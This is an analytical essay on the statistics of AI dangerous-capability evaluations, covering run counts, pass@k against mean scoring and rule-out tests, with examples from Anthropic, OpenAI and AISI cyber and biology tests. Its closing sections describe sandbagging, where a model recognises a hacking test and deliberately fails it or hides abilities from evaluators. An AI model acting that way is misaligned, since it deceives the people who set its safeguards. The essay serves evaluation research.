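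The number of runs matters more when a developer compares two models on the same tasks, because the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a real difference of two points on the 500 bugs takes about nine runs per model, and one point takes 36. On 42 problems with similar noise, detecting a difference of five points would take about 17 runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved an average of 15.4 problems, 1.2 fewer than Claude Opus 4, but with ten runs each, that gap could easily be chance.

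### 46 attempts at one task

Anthropic tested data deduplication with many runs of a single task. In the task, which METR published, the model has to write an efficient program that finds near-duplicate lines in a large file. An attempt succeeded if the program scored at least 80% on a measure that penalises both missed duplicates and false matches. Anthropic set the cutoff at a 20% success rate, reasoning that a model below it probably could not do software engineering work that takes a person two to eight hours.

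Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, are 21% to 47% for Opus 4 and 15% to 46% for Sonnet 4. A model whose true success rate was exactly at the 20% cutoff would do at least as well as Opus 4 about 3% of the time and at least as well as Sonnet 4 about 21% of the time. Opus 4's true rate was therefore probably above the cutoff, while Sonnet 4's may or may not have been.

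The difference between the two models hardly affected the decision. A rule-out needs good evidence that the rate is below 20%, and neither result came close to providing it. Anthropic concluded that the test was *saturated*, meaning that models now scored too high for it to support a rule-out, and stopped relying on it for that purpose.

These ranges describe success at this one task. In the formula, *n* is 1, so more attempts don't reduce the between-task variance, and estimating that variance takes at least two tasks. If tasks of this kind differed as much as the bugs did for DeepSWE-preview, the success rate on one randomly chosen task would typically be about 34 points away from the average over all tasks, while chance in the 46 attempts adds only about 7 points.

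This makes it less surprising that Opus 4 passed the cutoff on this test but stayed below the one for the 42 software problems, although Anthropic used both tests to judge the same level of engineering ability. The result also depended on the score Anthropic required for a successful attempt. Opus 4's median attempt scored 76.2%, so about half of its attempts would have counted as successes if the required score had been 76% instead of 80%.

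### One high score in robot training

To test for a higher level of research ability, Anthropic asked its models to train a simulated four-legged robot. It scaled the scores so that the cutoff, based on expert performance, was 1. One run by Claude Opus 4 on an easier variant reached 1.25, but its runs generally stayed well below the cutoff. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached 0.08.

How much this one success means depends on how many runs Opus 4 had. One success in four runs would be compatible with a true success rate from 5% to 70%, and one in 40 with a rate from 0.4% to 13%. Anthropic's description of the task doesn't state the number of runs, although Anthropic does give it for other tasks: ten runs for the 42 software problems, 46 and 29 for deduplication, and 30 attempts for each cyber challenge. The omission matters most when the result is a model's best score, because the best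 score tends to rise with every additional run.

Claude Sonnet 4's result is harder to interpret. The final model's best score was 0.35, but an earlier snapshot had scored right at the cutoff. Later training may have made the model worse at this task, or the earlier snapshot may have had a lucky run, as Opus 4 perhaps did. To tell which happened, we would need the full spread of scores from several runs of both snapshots, not only the best scores.

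Anthropic was sensible to count the scores of every snapshot. If the early snapshot really could do the task, that training process was able to produce the ability, and further training might bring it back. But testing more snapshots gives more chances for a lucky high score, so the practice will produce some false alarms. Anthropic did not treat the high scores as decisive here. It judged both models to be below this threshold because most of its other tests suggested they were.

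### Ten attempts at a network attack

AISI has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The following month, AISI reported that a newer snapshot of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

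Ten attempts per snapshot are too few to tell whether this apparent doubling is real. The Wilson ranges, 11% to 60% for the first snapshot and 31% to 83% for the second, overlap widely. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of successes and failures, equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. For that figure to fall below the usual 5% limit, the newer snapshot would have needed 9 completions against the first snapshot's 3. AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts per snapshot to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%.

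Even so, the newer snapshot was probably stronger. It also completed AISI's second practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version, and attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to people having tested the early one. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A modest improvement could well have doubled the completion rate, though these twenty attempts don't establish that it did.

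The same caution applies to comparing models from different companies. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. Neither figure shows that the two models were close, because such results would also be common if one model were twice as reliable as the other. GPT-5.5's scores on a larger collection of separate hacking tasks gave Axios better evidence.

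The exact success rate matters little if a threshold depends only on whether a model can carry out such an attack at all. The first three completions showed that it can on this network, whether the true rate is 30% or 60%. But an estimate of expected harm would be roughly twice as high at 60% as at 30%. In both cases, ten attempts at one network test only one task, and results can differ a lot between networks. The first snapshot, for example, got stuck partway through the second network. AISI also points out that its networks lack the active defenders and security tools that many real ones have.

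AISI prints the number of runs under its charts, which makes this kind of check possible. On the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs with the full computing budget, while several older models had 15 runs with a tenth of the budget and only five with the full budget. The chart also shows each model's best and worst runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. These averages include partial progress in failed attempts, which a count of completions leaves out.

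## Should the average attempt count, or the best of many?

If a model completes AISI's network attack in three of ten attempts, a tester can report a 30% success rate or report that the model can carry out the attack. Developers use both kinds of scoring, sometimes in the same document, and the choice can determine whether a result crosses a cutoff.

### Four scores from the same attempts

A model's *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which testers estimate by averaging over many attempts. Its *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If testers score attempts on a scale instead of as pass or fail, they can report the *best-of-k*, the highest score among *k* attempts. The strictest measure is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

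If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*ᵏ. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | At least 1 success in 5 | At least 1 success in 30 | 5 successes in 5 |
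|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 79% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 59% |

Safeguards have to hold every time, so the strictest measure suits them. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets *n* attempts to extract harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. In another, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it was reading. If the attacks were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of getting through at least once.

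Estimating pass@k from a few attempts takes some care. The obvious method puts the observed success rate into the formula, so 2 successes in 10 attempts give a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On average this method gives too low an answer. If a model's true rate is 20%, its true pass@5 is 67%, but estimates from ten attempts average only 59%, because unlucky samples lower the result more than lucky ones raise it. For a rule-out, that error is in the dangerous direction. Chen and colleagues (2021) gave a formula without this bias:

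pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *c* the number of successes, and C(*a*, *b*) the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of those choices contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. The Wilson range for 2 successes in 10 attempts is 6% to 51%, which corresponds to a pass@5 from 25% to 97%. The formula also can't estimate pass@30 from ten attempts, since *n* must be at least *k*.

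Testers have to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, because extra attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the challenges in SRE-Bench on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. SRE-Bench is a set of 262 challenges in working out what a program does without its source code. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every challenge, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts.

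### When the attacker can check

In much software exploitation, an attacker can quickly tell whether an attempt worked. Someone with a copy of the target software can run a model's attempts against it and discard the failures. The right measure is then pass@k, with *k* set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4's hacking challenges as pass@30. It argued that even moderate success rates could help people who attack web applications, since they can test locally and failure has few consequences for them.

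Computing costs are unlikely to stop such an attacker. The median successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, cost $168, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A weaker model that cost as much per attempt but succeeded only 5% of the time would need 20 attempts per success on average (1/*p*), costing about $3,400. Anthropic estimates that an attack a large company has to clean up typically does millions or tens of millions of dollars in damage. An attacker's profit may be much smaller than the damage, but $3,400 would still deter few attackers.

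On a live network, a failed attempt can also alert the defenders. Suppose each failure gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and an attacker who isn't caught keeps trying. The chance of eventual success is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

An attacker who has a 5% chance of success per attempt and is never caught is certain to succeed eventually. If each failure carries a 10% risk of getting caught, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 34%, and at a 50% risk it is about 10%. When defenders are alert, pass@1 is therefore a better estimate of the attacker's chance of success than pass@30.

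Anthropic made a similar point about its nine challenges in attacking insecure programs on remote servers. It considered consistent success at them a likely minimum for meaningful help, partly because real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. Yet it scored these challenges as pass@30 too, so one success in 30 attempts counted as a solve, and Opus 4 solved five. This scoring is sensible for ruling out the capability, since a model that fails a challenge 30 times is not consistent at it. But the five solves can't support ruling it in, because they don't show consistent success.

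An attacker's check can also be wrong. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it produced a working exploit. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version. A real attacker with that copy might have believed the exploit was finished. When the experts asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, it succeeded after another 12 hours, so the faulty check caused little more than a delay in this case.

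For the strongest models, the choice of measure may soon stop mattering on tests like these, because a model that succeeds every time gets the same score on all four measures. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the test was easier than planned. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at about 15 hours, which is slow for one attempt but wouldn't stop someone who can run many copies at once.

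### When the attacker cannot check

Anthropic made the opposite argument about its "creative biology" questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the questions, which cover unusual ways of engineering harmless biological systems. They are a weak stand-in for the ability to help develop a novel weapon. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 on average, and 0.81 when Anthropic kept only the best of 30 answers to each question. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.37 on average and 0.74 with the best of 30.

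Anthropic considered the mean more faithful because the answers are hard to verify and an adversary could not tell which ones were correct. The mean is the right measure for someone with no ability to judge the answers, since picking one of the 30 at random gives an expected score of 0.45, and having more answers to pick from would not raise it.

Even an attacker who knows no biology could ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 30 answers is correct about 86% of the time. This method lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is correct 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 14% of the time. The method is also harder to use on open-ended questions because the answers are all worded differently.

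Even unreliable judgment helps an attacker choose among answers. For a rough calculation, suppose that each answer is either right or wrong, and that Opus 4 always fails 19% of the questions and is equally likely to get any of the others right. These assumptions reproduce both of its published scores. Suppose also that an attacker looks through the 30 answers to a question, accepts those that seem right, and uses one of them at random.

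| The attacker's judgment | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 45% |
| Accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 53% |
| Accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 68% |
| Never makes a mistake | 81% |

The right score therefore depends on who the attacker is, and here the mean looks too low. Anthropic used this test for the higher of its biological thresholds, which its report on the later Claude Opus 4.5 describes as raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. (Anthropic also admits there that its understanding of such actors is limited.) A state programme employs biologists, who should be much better than a novice at spotting a wrong answer. It could also test answers in a laboratory, although experiments are slow and expensive enough that it might not be able to run 30 of them.

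Anthropic gave the 0.45 little weight. It had set no passing score, and it found the result weakly reassuring only because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored about the same, 0.41 ± 0.1. Such a comparison depends less on the choice of measure, since Opus 4 led Sonnet 4 by 8 points on the mean and 7 on the best of 30. But SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%, and all three models scored far above that on either measure.

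### Two virology tasks

In a long task, an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether they can check each step or only the final result. In an invented task with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, a single attempt succeeds 3% of the time. An attacker who can check only the final result and makes five complete attempts succeeds 15% of the time. One who can check every step and try each up to five times succeeds 85% of the time.

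Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 two long virology tasks, each covering workflow design and laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would support a rule-out for the lower biological threshold, a score above 80% would support a rule-in, and anything between called for more evaluation. On the first task, reported as "max of 5", Opus 4 scored 0.83 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. On the second, reported as "pass@5", Opus 4 scored 0.72 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.635.

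If the labels have their usual meanings, "max of 5" is the best of five graded scores, and "pass@5" is the chance of at least one full success in five attempts. The two scores would then be on different scales, but Anthropic applied the same cutoffs to both.

An 80% cutoff is also easier to reach with the best of five attempts than with their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is 2.04 above it. If the standard deviation were 0.10 (an invented figure), a best-of-five score of 0.83 would correspond to a mean of about 0.71. Opus 4's average would then have fallen in the middle zone instead of above the rule-in cutoff.

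These results are hard to reconcile with the argument about creative biology. A novice would also have trouble checking a long laboratory plan, so the same reasoning would support using the mean here. The best defence of "max of 5" is that it's cautious, because it makes a rule-out harder to reach, and Anthropic did give Opus 4 the stronger safeguards. But the cautious choice on the creative-biology questions would have been the best of 30, and Anthropic chose the more reassuring number. It did publish both numbers for those questions, so readers can draw a different conclusion.

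### A training task on both sides of the cutoff

In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, the model had to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The cutoff was an average speed-up of 4 times, which matches an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4's "average best speedup" was 2.99 times and Sonnet 4's was 1.88, but the best runs of both models exceeded 4. The phrase "average best speedup" suggests that Anthropic took the best result from each run and averaged them.

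Anyone can check a result here by timing the program, so a company that wanted to automate its research could start many runs and keep the fastest program. Anthropic's reasoning about who can verify an answer therefore favours counting the best run in this case, and that run was above the cutoff.

There are three reasons not to accept that conclusion fully. The expert might also have done better with several attempts. A speed-up that looks harmless on a small model could make a full-sized one learn worse, and finding that out would be slow and expensive. Much of a researcher's work also has no score to maximise. Still, comparing 2.99 with 4 makes the rule-out from this test look stronger than it is.

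Anthropic's choice of measure varied across its other tests of Opus 4 as well:

| Test | Measure | Opus 4's score | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model faster | average over runs | 2.99 times | 4 times |
| Building tools to help a weaker model in a text-based task | best run | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| Writing a compiler (basic tests) | average | 64% | 90% |
| Attacking web applications | pass@30 | 12 of 15 | none |

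The text-based task gives the strongest evidence of the four that the model has not crossed the risk threshold, because even the best run fell well short of the cutoff. Using the average instead of the best run changes the outcome only when the cutoff lies between the two, as it did for the training task.

### Changing the measure from one model to the next

OpenAI uses several measures within one field. For SRE-Bench it reports both pass@1 and pass@4. On ExploitBench, which has 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component, it pools five attempts. Each vulnerability has 16 milestones, and a model that reaches three of them in one attempt and three others in the next gets credit for six. If any attempt reaches full control, the vulnerability counts as completely solved. Pooling is more generous than taking the best of five attempts, because no single attempt has to reach all the credited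 milestones. OpenAI also adjusted the scoring between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which raised scores slightly, so the scores published at the two models' launches are not quite comparable.

In biology, OpenAI mostly reports the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and uses other methods to estimate an upper bound. It counts refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score on one 60-question test from 63% to 90%, above the 80% cutoff. On a protein-prediction test, two versions of the model scored 0.40 and 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher score. Both choices are cautious, but neither measures how much an attacker would gain by asking the same question again.

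The testing company Irregular ran the same kinds of hacking challenges on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and its results show how much the choice of measure can affect a comparison. Of 10 long attack scenarios, Sol solved 6 at least once and Astra solved 9, one and a half times as many. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on these scenarios more than doubled, from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On a set of shorter challenges, OpenAI reported that Sol had solved all 22 at least once, while Astra solved only 20. Yet Astra had a higher average success rate than Sol in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (100% versus 91%) and in simulated network attacks (100% versus 98%), and a lower one only in evading detection (52% versus 56%).

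A count of challenges "solved at least once" means little without the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would solve it at least once 19% of the time with four attempts and 40% of the time with ten.

Anthropic seems to have moved from pass@30 towards averages. It reported that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 challenges (56%) on Cybench, a public hacking test, under pass@30. A table in epheria's *Claude Mythos Preview Analysis*, taken from Anthropic's later report on Mythos Preview, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a pass@1 of 0.89 over 30 attempts at each of 35 challenges. A model's pass@1 can't be higher than its pass@30 on the same challenges, so the real improvement was probably larger than the rise from 56% to 89% suggests, although the smaller set of challenges may account for part of that rise.

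Developers could avoid these problems by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task, as AISI does. GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. Readers can calculate from these counts that the chance of at least one success in three attempts was about 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for GPT-5.5. The chance of success in all three attempts was about 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same method gives zero for GPT-5.5 because it succeeded only twice.

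## When does a run of failures show that a capability is absent?

The first snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview never completed AISI's second practice network. It may have lacked the ability, or it may have had a small chance of success on each attempt and been unlucky. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a one-in-three chance of failing ten times in a row. Before ruling out a capability, a developer needs to know how high the model's success rate could plausibly be, given the failures.

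### From zero successes to an upper limit

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats ruling out a capability as a one-sided test. The developer first states a limit, a success rate below which it would treat the capability as absent. After *n* independent attempts with *k* successes, it calculates the probability that a model with a true success rate exactly at the limit would have *k* or fewer successes. If that probability is 5% or less, the developer concludes that the true rate is below the limit. The test is one-sided because this conclusion is wrong only if the true rate is too high. It therefore puts the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end, whereas a two-sided 95% range puts 2.5% at each end.

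With no successes, the calculation is short. A model with success rate *p* fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the failures leave open is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the bound can be approximated as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it for medical readers in 1983.

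| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate left open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 attempts, all of them failures. With fewer attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have more than a 5% chance of failing every one.

If testing limits a model's success rate to at most 1% per attempt, an attacker who can check results and try 100 times could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can make as many attempts as the tester did, a test with no successes doesn't rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. To lower that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 58 attempts, all of them failures, for every attempt the attacker can make, or nearly 6,000 for an attacker with 100 tries.

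### The chance of clearing a harmless model

A rule-out test can also fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, the developer runs 300 attempts, and the model's true rate is 0.5%. The model would have no successes in only 22% of such tests (0.995³⁰⁰). In the other 78%, it would succeed at least once, and the developer couldn't rule the capability out. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in about a quarter of tests.

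Allowing a few successes makes the test more likely to clear a model whose true success rate is below the limit, but it requires more attempts. For the same 1% limit, the developer can accept one success in 473 attempts or two in 628. To have an 80% chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.5%, it would need roughly 1,900 attempts and would have to accept up to 12 successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derived exact tests and power curves for this problem and applied them to published results. They found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported the absence of a capability were underpowered, meaning that they included too few attempts to support that conclusion. This finding depends on the success rate used as the limit. Safety policies usually refer to "significant" help or a "reliable" ability rather than a success rate, so Bukkapatnam and Karuturi had to use the limits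 that the policy claims implied. A developer could reply that it meant a looser limit, but it should then specify that limit.

### Stopping early and carrying on

A developer who gets one success in 299 attempts might continue to 473, where one success is acceptable, and then to 628 if there is a second. Each of these tests has a 5% error rate if the developer chooses it in advance. Moving from one to the next after seeing the results would wrongly clear a model whose true success rate is at the 1% limit about 9% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares control programs for robots, warns against the same practice.

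*Sequential* tests let the developer look at the results after every attempt without inflating the error rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates the odds between two success rates after each attempt. In an invented example, the rates are the 1% limit and a harmless 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the harmless rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success divides the odds by ten, and it takes about 254 further failures to make up for that. The developer stops when the odds are high enough to rule out the capability or low enough to give up on ruling it out.

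The fixed test, which allows one success in 473 attempts, clears a model with a 0.1% success rate 92% of the time. A sequential test designed for the same error rates stops after 322 attempts if all of them fail, which happens with such a model about 72% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction in attempts at up to 40% when the model lacks the capability. The robotics paper also reports up to 40% fewer trials than other leading methods, which matters more there because every trial occupies a physical robot.

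No stopping rule can clear a model for a 1% limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, after fewer than 299 straight failures, because a model at the limit would fail every attempt in a shorter run more than 5% of the time. Sequential testing saves attempts relative to a fixed test with decent power, but few published rule-outs use nearly as many attempts as such a test. It would still help with planning. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators of language models should adopt it because a fixed number of tasks is more than some purposes need and too few for others.

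### Ruling out several capabilities at once

Developers rarely test for only one capability. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten unrelated capabilities, and the developer tests each with a 5% error rate, the developer will wrongly rule out at least one capability 40% of the time. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test has a 0.5% error rate, and the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a success rate of 1% or more rises from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on a method by Simes, which ranks the results and applies a less strict standard to the weaker ones.

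A developer needs the correction if it relaxes safeguards separately for each capability it rules out, because any single mistake then wrongly relaxes a safeguard. If it relaxes them only when all ten tests come out clean, the chance of wrongly doing so is already at most 5% without the correction, because the test for a capability the model does have must miss it. But this rule reduces power. A harmless model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only 11% of the time.

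### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper limit shows which success rates remain possible, but not how far a test with no successes should shift an official's existing opinion of the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, calculates the largest shift that a test of a given size can justify.

Kaur's main subject is how often a model gives harmful answers to a set of prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for attempts at a dangerous task. It compares an unsafe model, which produces harm at rate *u*, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate *s*. After *n* clean attempts, the odds that the model is the unsafe one get multiplied by:

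((1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If all 520 answers are harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.57%, or one in 174. How much this result shifts the odds that the model is acceptable depends heavily on how often an unsafe model would give harmful answers. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model gives them half as often as an unsafe one.

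| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Shift towards "acceptable" after 520 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 times |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 times |

If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, it should have produced about five in the test, so finding none is strong evidence that the developer's model is safe. If the rate is 0.01%, a safe model and an unsafe one would both probably have produced none, so the result provides almost no evidence about which one the developer has. Kaur uses this to defend safety tests against critics who think them close to worthless, but concedes that no test of a practical size is enough for rare harms.

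The paper claims that, when harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm. With 520 prompts and an unsafe model that would answer harmfully 1% of the time, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. But both results are reassuring in this case. As Kaur notes, a single harmful answer is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would give about five. For a single harm to be evidence that the model is unsafe and still be outweighed by a clean result, an unsafe model's rate of harm must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

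The table's figures also depend on what counts as acceptable. If a model with the 1% rate is compared with one that never produces the harm, 520 clean answers shift the odds by a factor of 186, not 14. This may be the more natural comparison for a capability that a model either has or lacks. Kaur acknowledges that the rates of harm are assumed, since published estimates for the strongest models are scarce.

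If officials start from even odds and consider a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. In Kaur's setting, that takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has 2,100 prompts.

### A few good attempts can beat thousands of poor ones

Experts can't write thousands of tasks for most dangerous capabilities, but testers can reduce the number needed to rule one out. The formula depends on the gap between how often a capable model succeeds *in the test* and how often an incapable one does, and testers can widen that gap.

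Suppose a skilled team spends a week trying to get a model to do something dangerous. If the team would succeed with 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones (through false positives, say), one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the figure for incapable models were 85%, the same failure would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. The figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

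The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sent the model hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depended on the answers to earlier ones. Counting the prompts as independent attempts would greatly exaggerate the evidence that the capability is absent.

To use this approach, a developer has to know how often its procedure detects a capability that is present. It can measure this with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a model failed because it lacks the capability or because the test missed it.

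### No full success with ten biological agents

Anthropic reported a run of failures for Claude Opus 4 on SecureBio's test of evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The test uses ten biological agents and six grading criteria, and a model reaches the cutoff if it succeeds fully with at least one agent. None of the models Anthropic tested did so in any trial.

A cutoff of one success is the lowest possible, and it becomes more cautious as the number of trials increases. A model with a 10% success rate would reach it 65% of the time in ten trials and 99% of the time in 50. Anthropic doesn't state how many trials it ran per agent, so the table covers several possible numbers.

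| Trials per agent, all failed | Highest average success rate across the ten agents | Highest success rate with any one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The last column matters more here because one agent is enough to reach the cutoff. Five trials per agent could not rule out a model that succeeds almost half the time with one agent and never with the other nine. With 30 trials per agent, the developer could be fairly confident about these ten, but it would learn little about other agents from running more trials. Even if the ten were a random sample and the model definitely couldn't handle any of them, it might still handle up to 26% of untested agents.

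The models' partial successes make their zero success rate harder to interpret. Every model could meet one of two main requirements, but none met both at once. If a model met each requirement 30% of the time, independently, it would meet both 9% of the time and would still fail ten trials in a row 39% of the time. However, all the models commonly failed criteria that Anthropic considered critical, which suggests that they were further from success than this example assumes. The success rate and number of trials for each criterion would be more informative than the overall zero.

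No tested model passed, so none could serve as a positive control, and Anthropic gives no result for human experts on this test. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also scored lower than their predecessor on one criterion. Anthropic attributed this to the newer models' different approach to the work and was still investigating, so at least part of the score reflected the approach a model chose. The lack of passes could not settle the matter for Opus 4, because other biology tests had already prevented a rule-out. It mattered more for Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic did rule out the lower biological threshold.

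### What more attempts cannot cure

All these bounds apply to the success rate under the conditions of the test. A model can fail every time because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In a published test, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More attempts in the first test would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown what the model could do with better scaffolding.

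Anthropic tried to avoid mistaking failures for a missing capability when it tested Opus 4. It gave the model search and specialist tools, let it reason at length, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts. It also tested versions without safety training, but the finished models scored higher on one of the long virology tasks. Removing a model's tendency to refuse doesn't necessarily produce the most capable version, so testers have to test both kinds.

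A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a hacking test and deliberately fails it, leading the developer to choose weak safeguards. If the model has adopted a policy of failing such tests, its attempts are not independent, and 300 failures provide hardly more information than the first few.

Suppose officials start from even odds that a model has a capability, and think there is a 10% chance that a capable model would fail every attempt under the test's conditions, whether because of weak prompting or sandbagging. However many attempts fail, the probability that the model has the capability can't fall below about 9% (0.1/1.1). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, officials need that probability to be below 5% before they rule the capability out, and more failed attempts can't lower it that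 far. They have to reduce the 10%, by improving the prompts and tools or by finding evidence that the model isn't holding back.

### Can tests set an upper bound at all?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can set only *lower* bounds on a model's ability. A failure proves little, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. Better scaffolding or further training might turn the failure into a success, and a model that almost manages each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from material it reads while working on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

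Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical version of the argument that covers models that hide what they can do. It compares which inputs the model and its evaluator can tell apart. A person with full colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind by giving the same answer for red and green, but a colour-blind person can't pretend to see the difference for long. Similarly, a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and more, can answer as if it couldn't draw the extra ones, and the evaluator can't detect this from its answers. Mahran concludes that ruling out a capability from behaviour alone requires assuming that the model cooperates, and that pressing such a model harder doesn't help.

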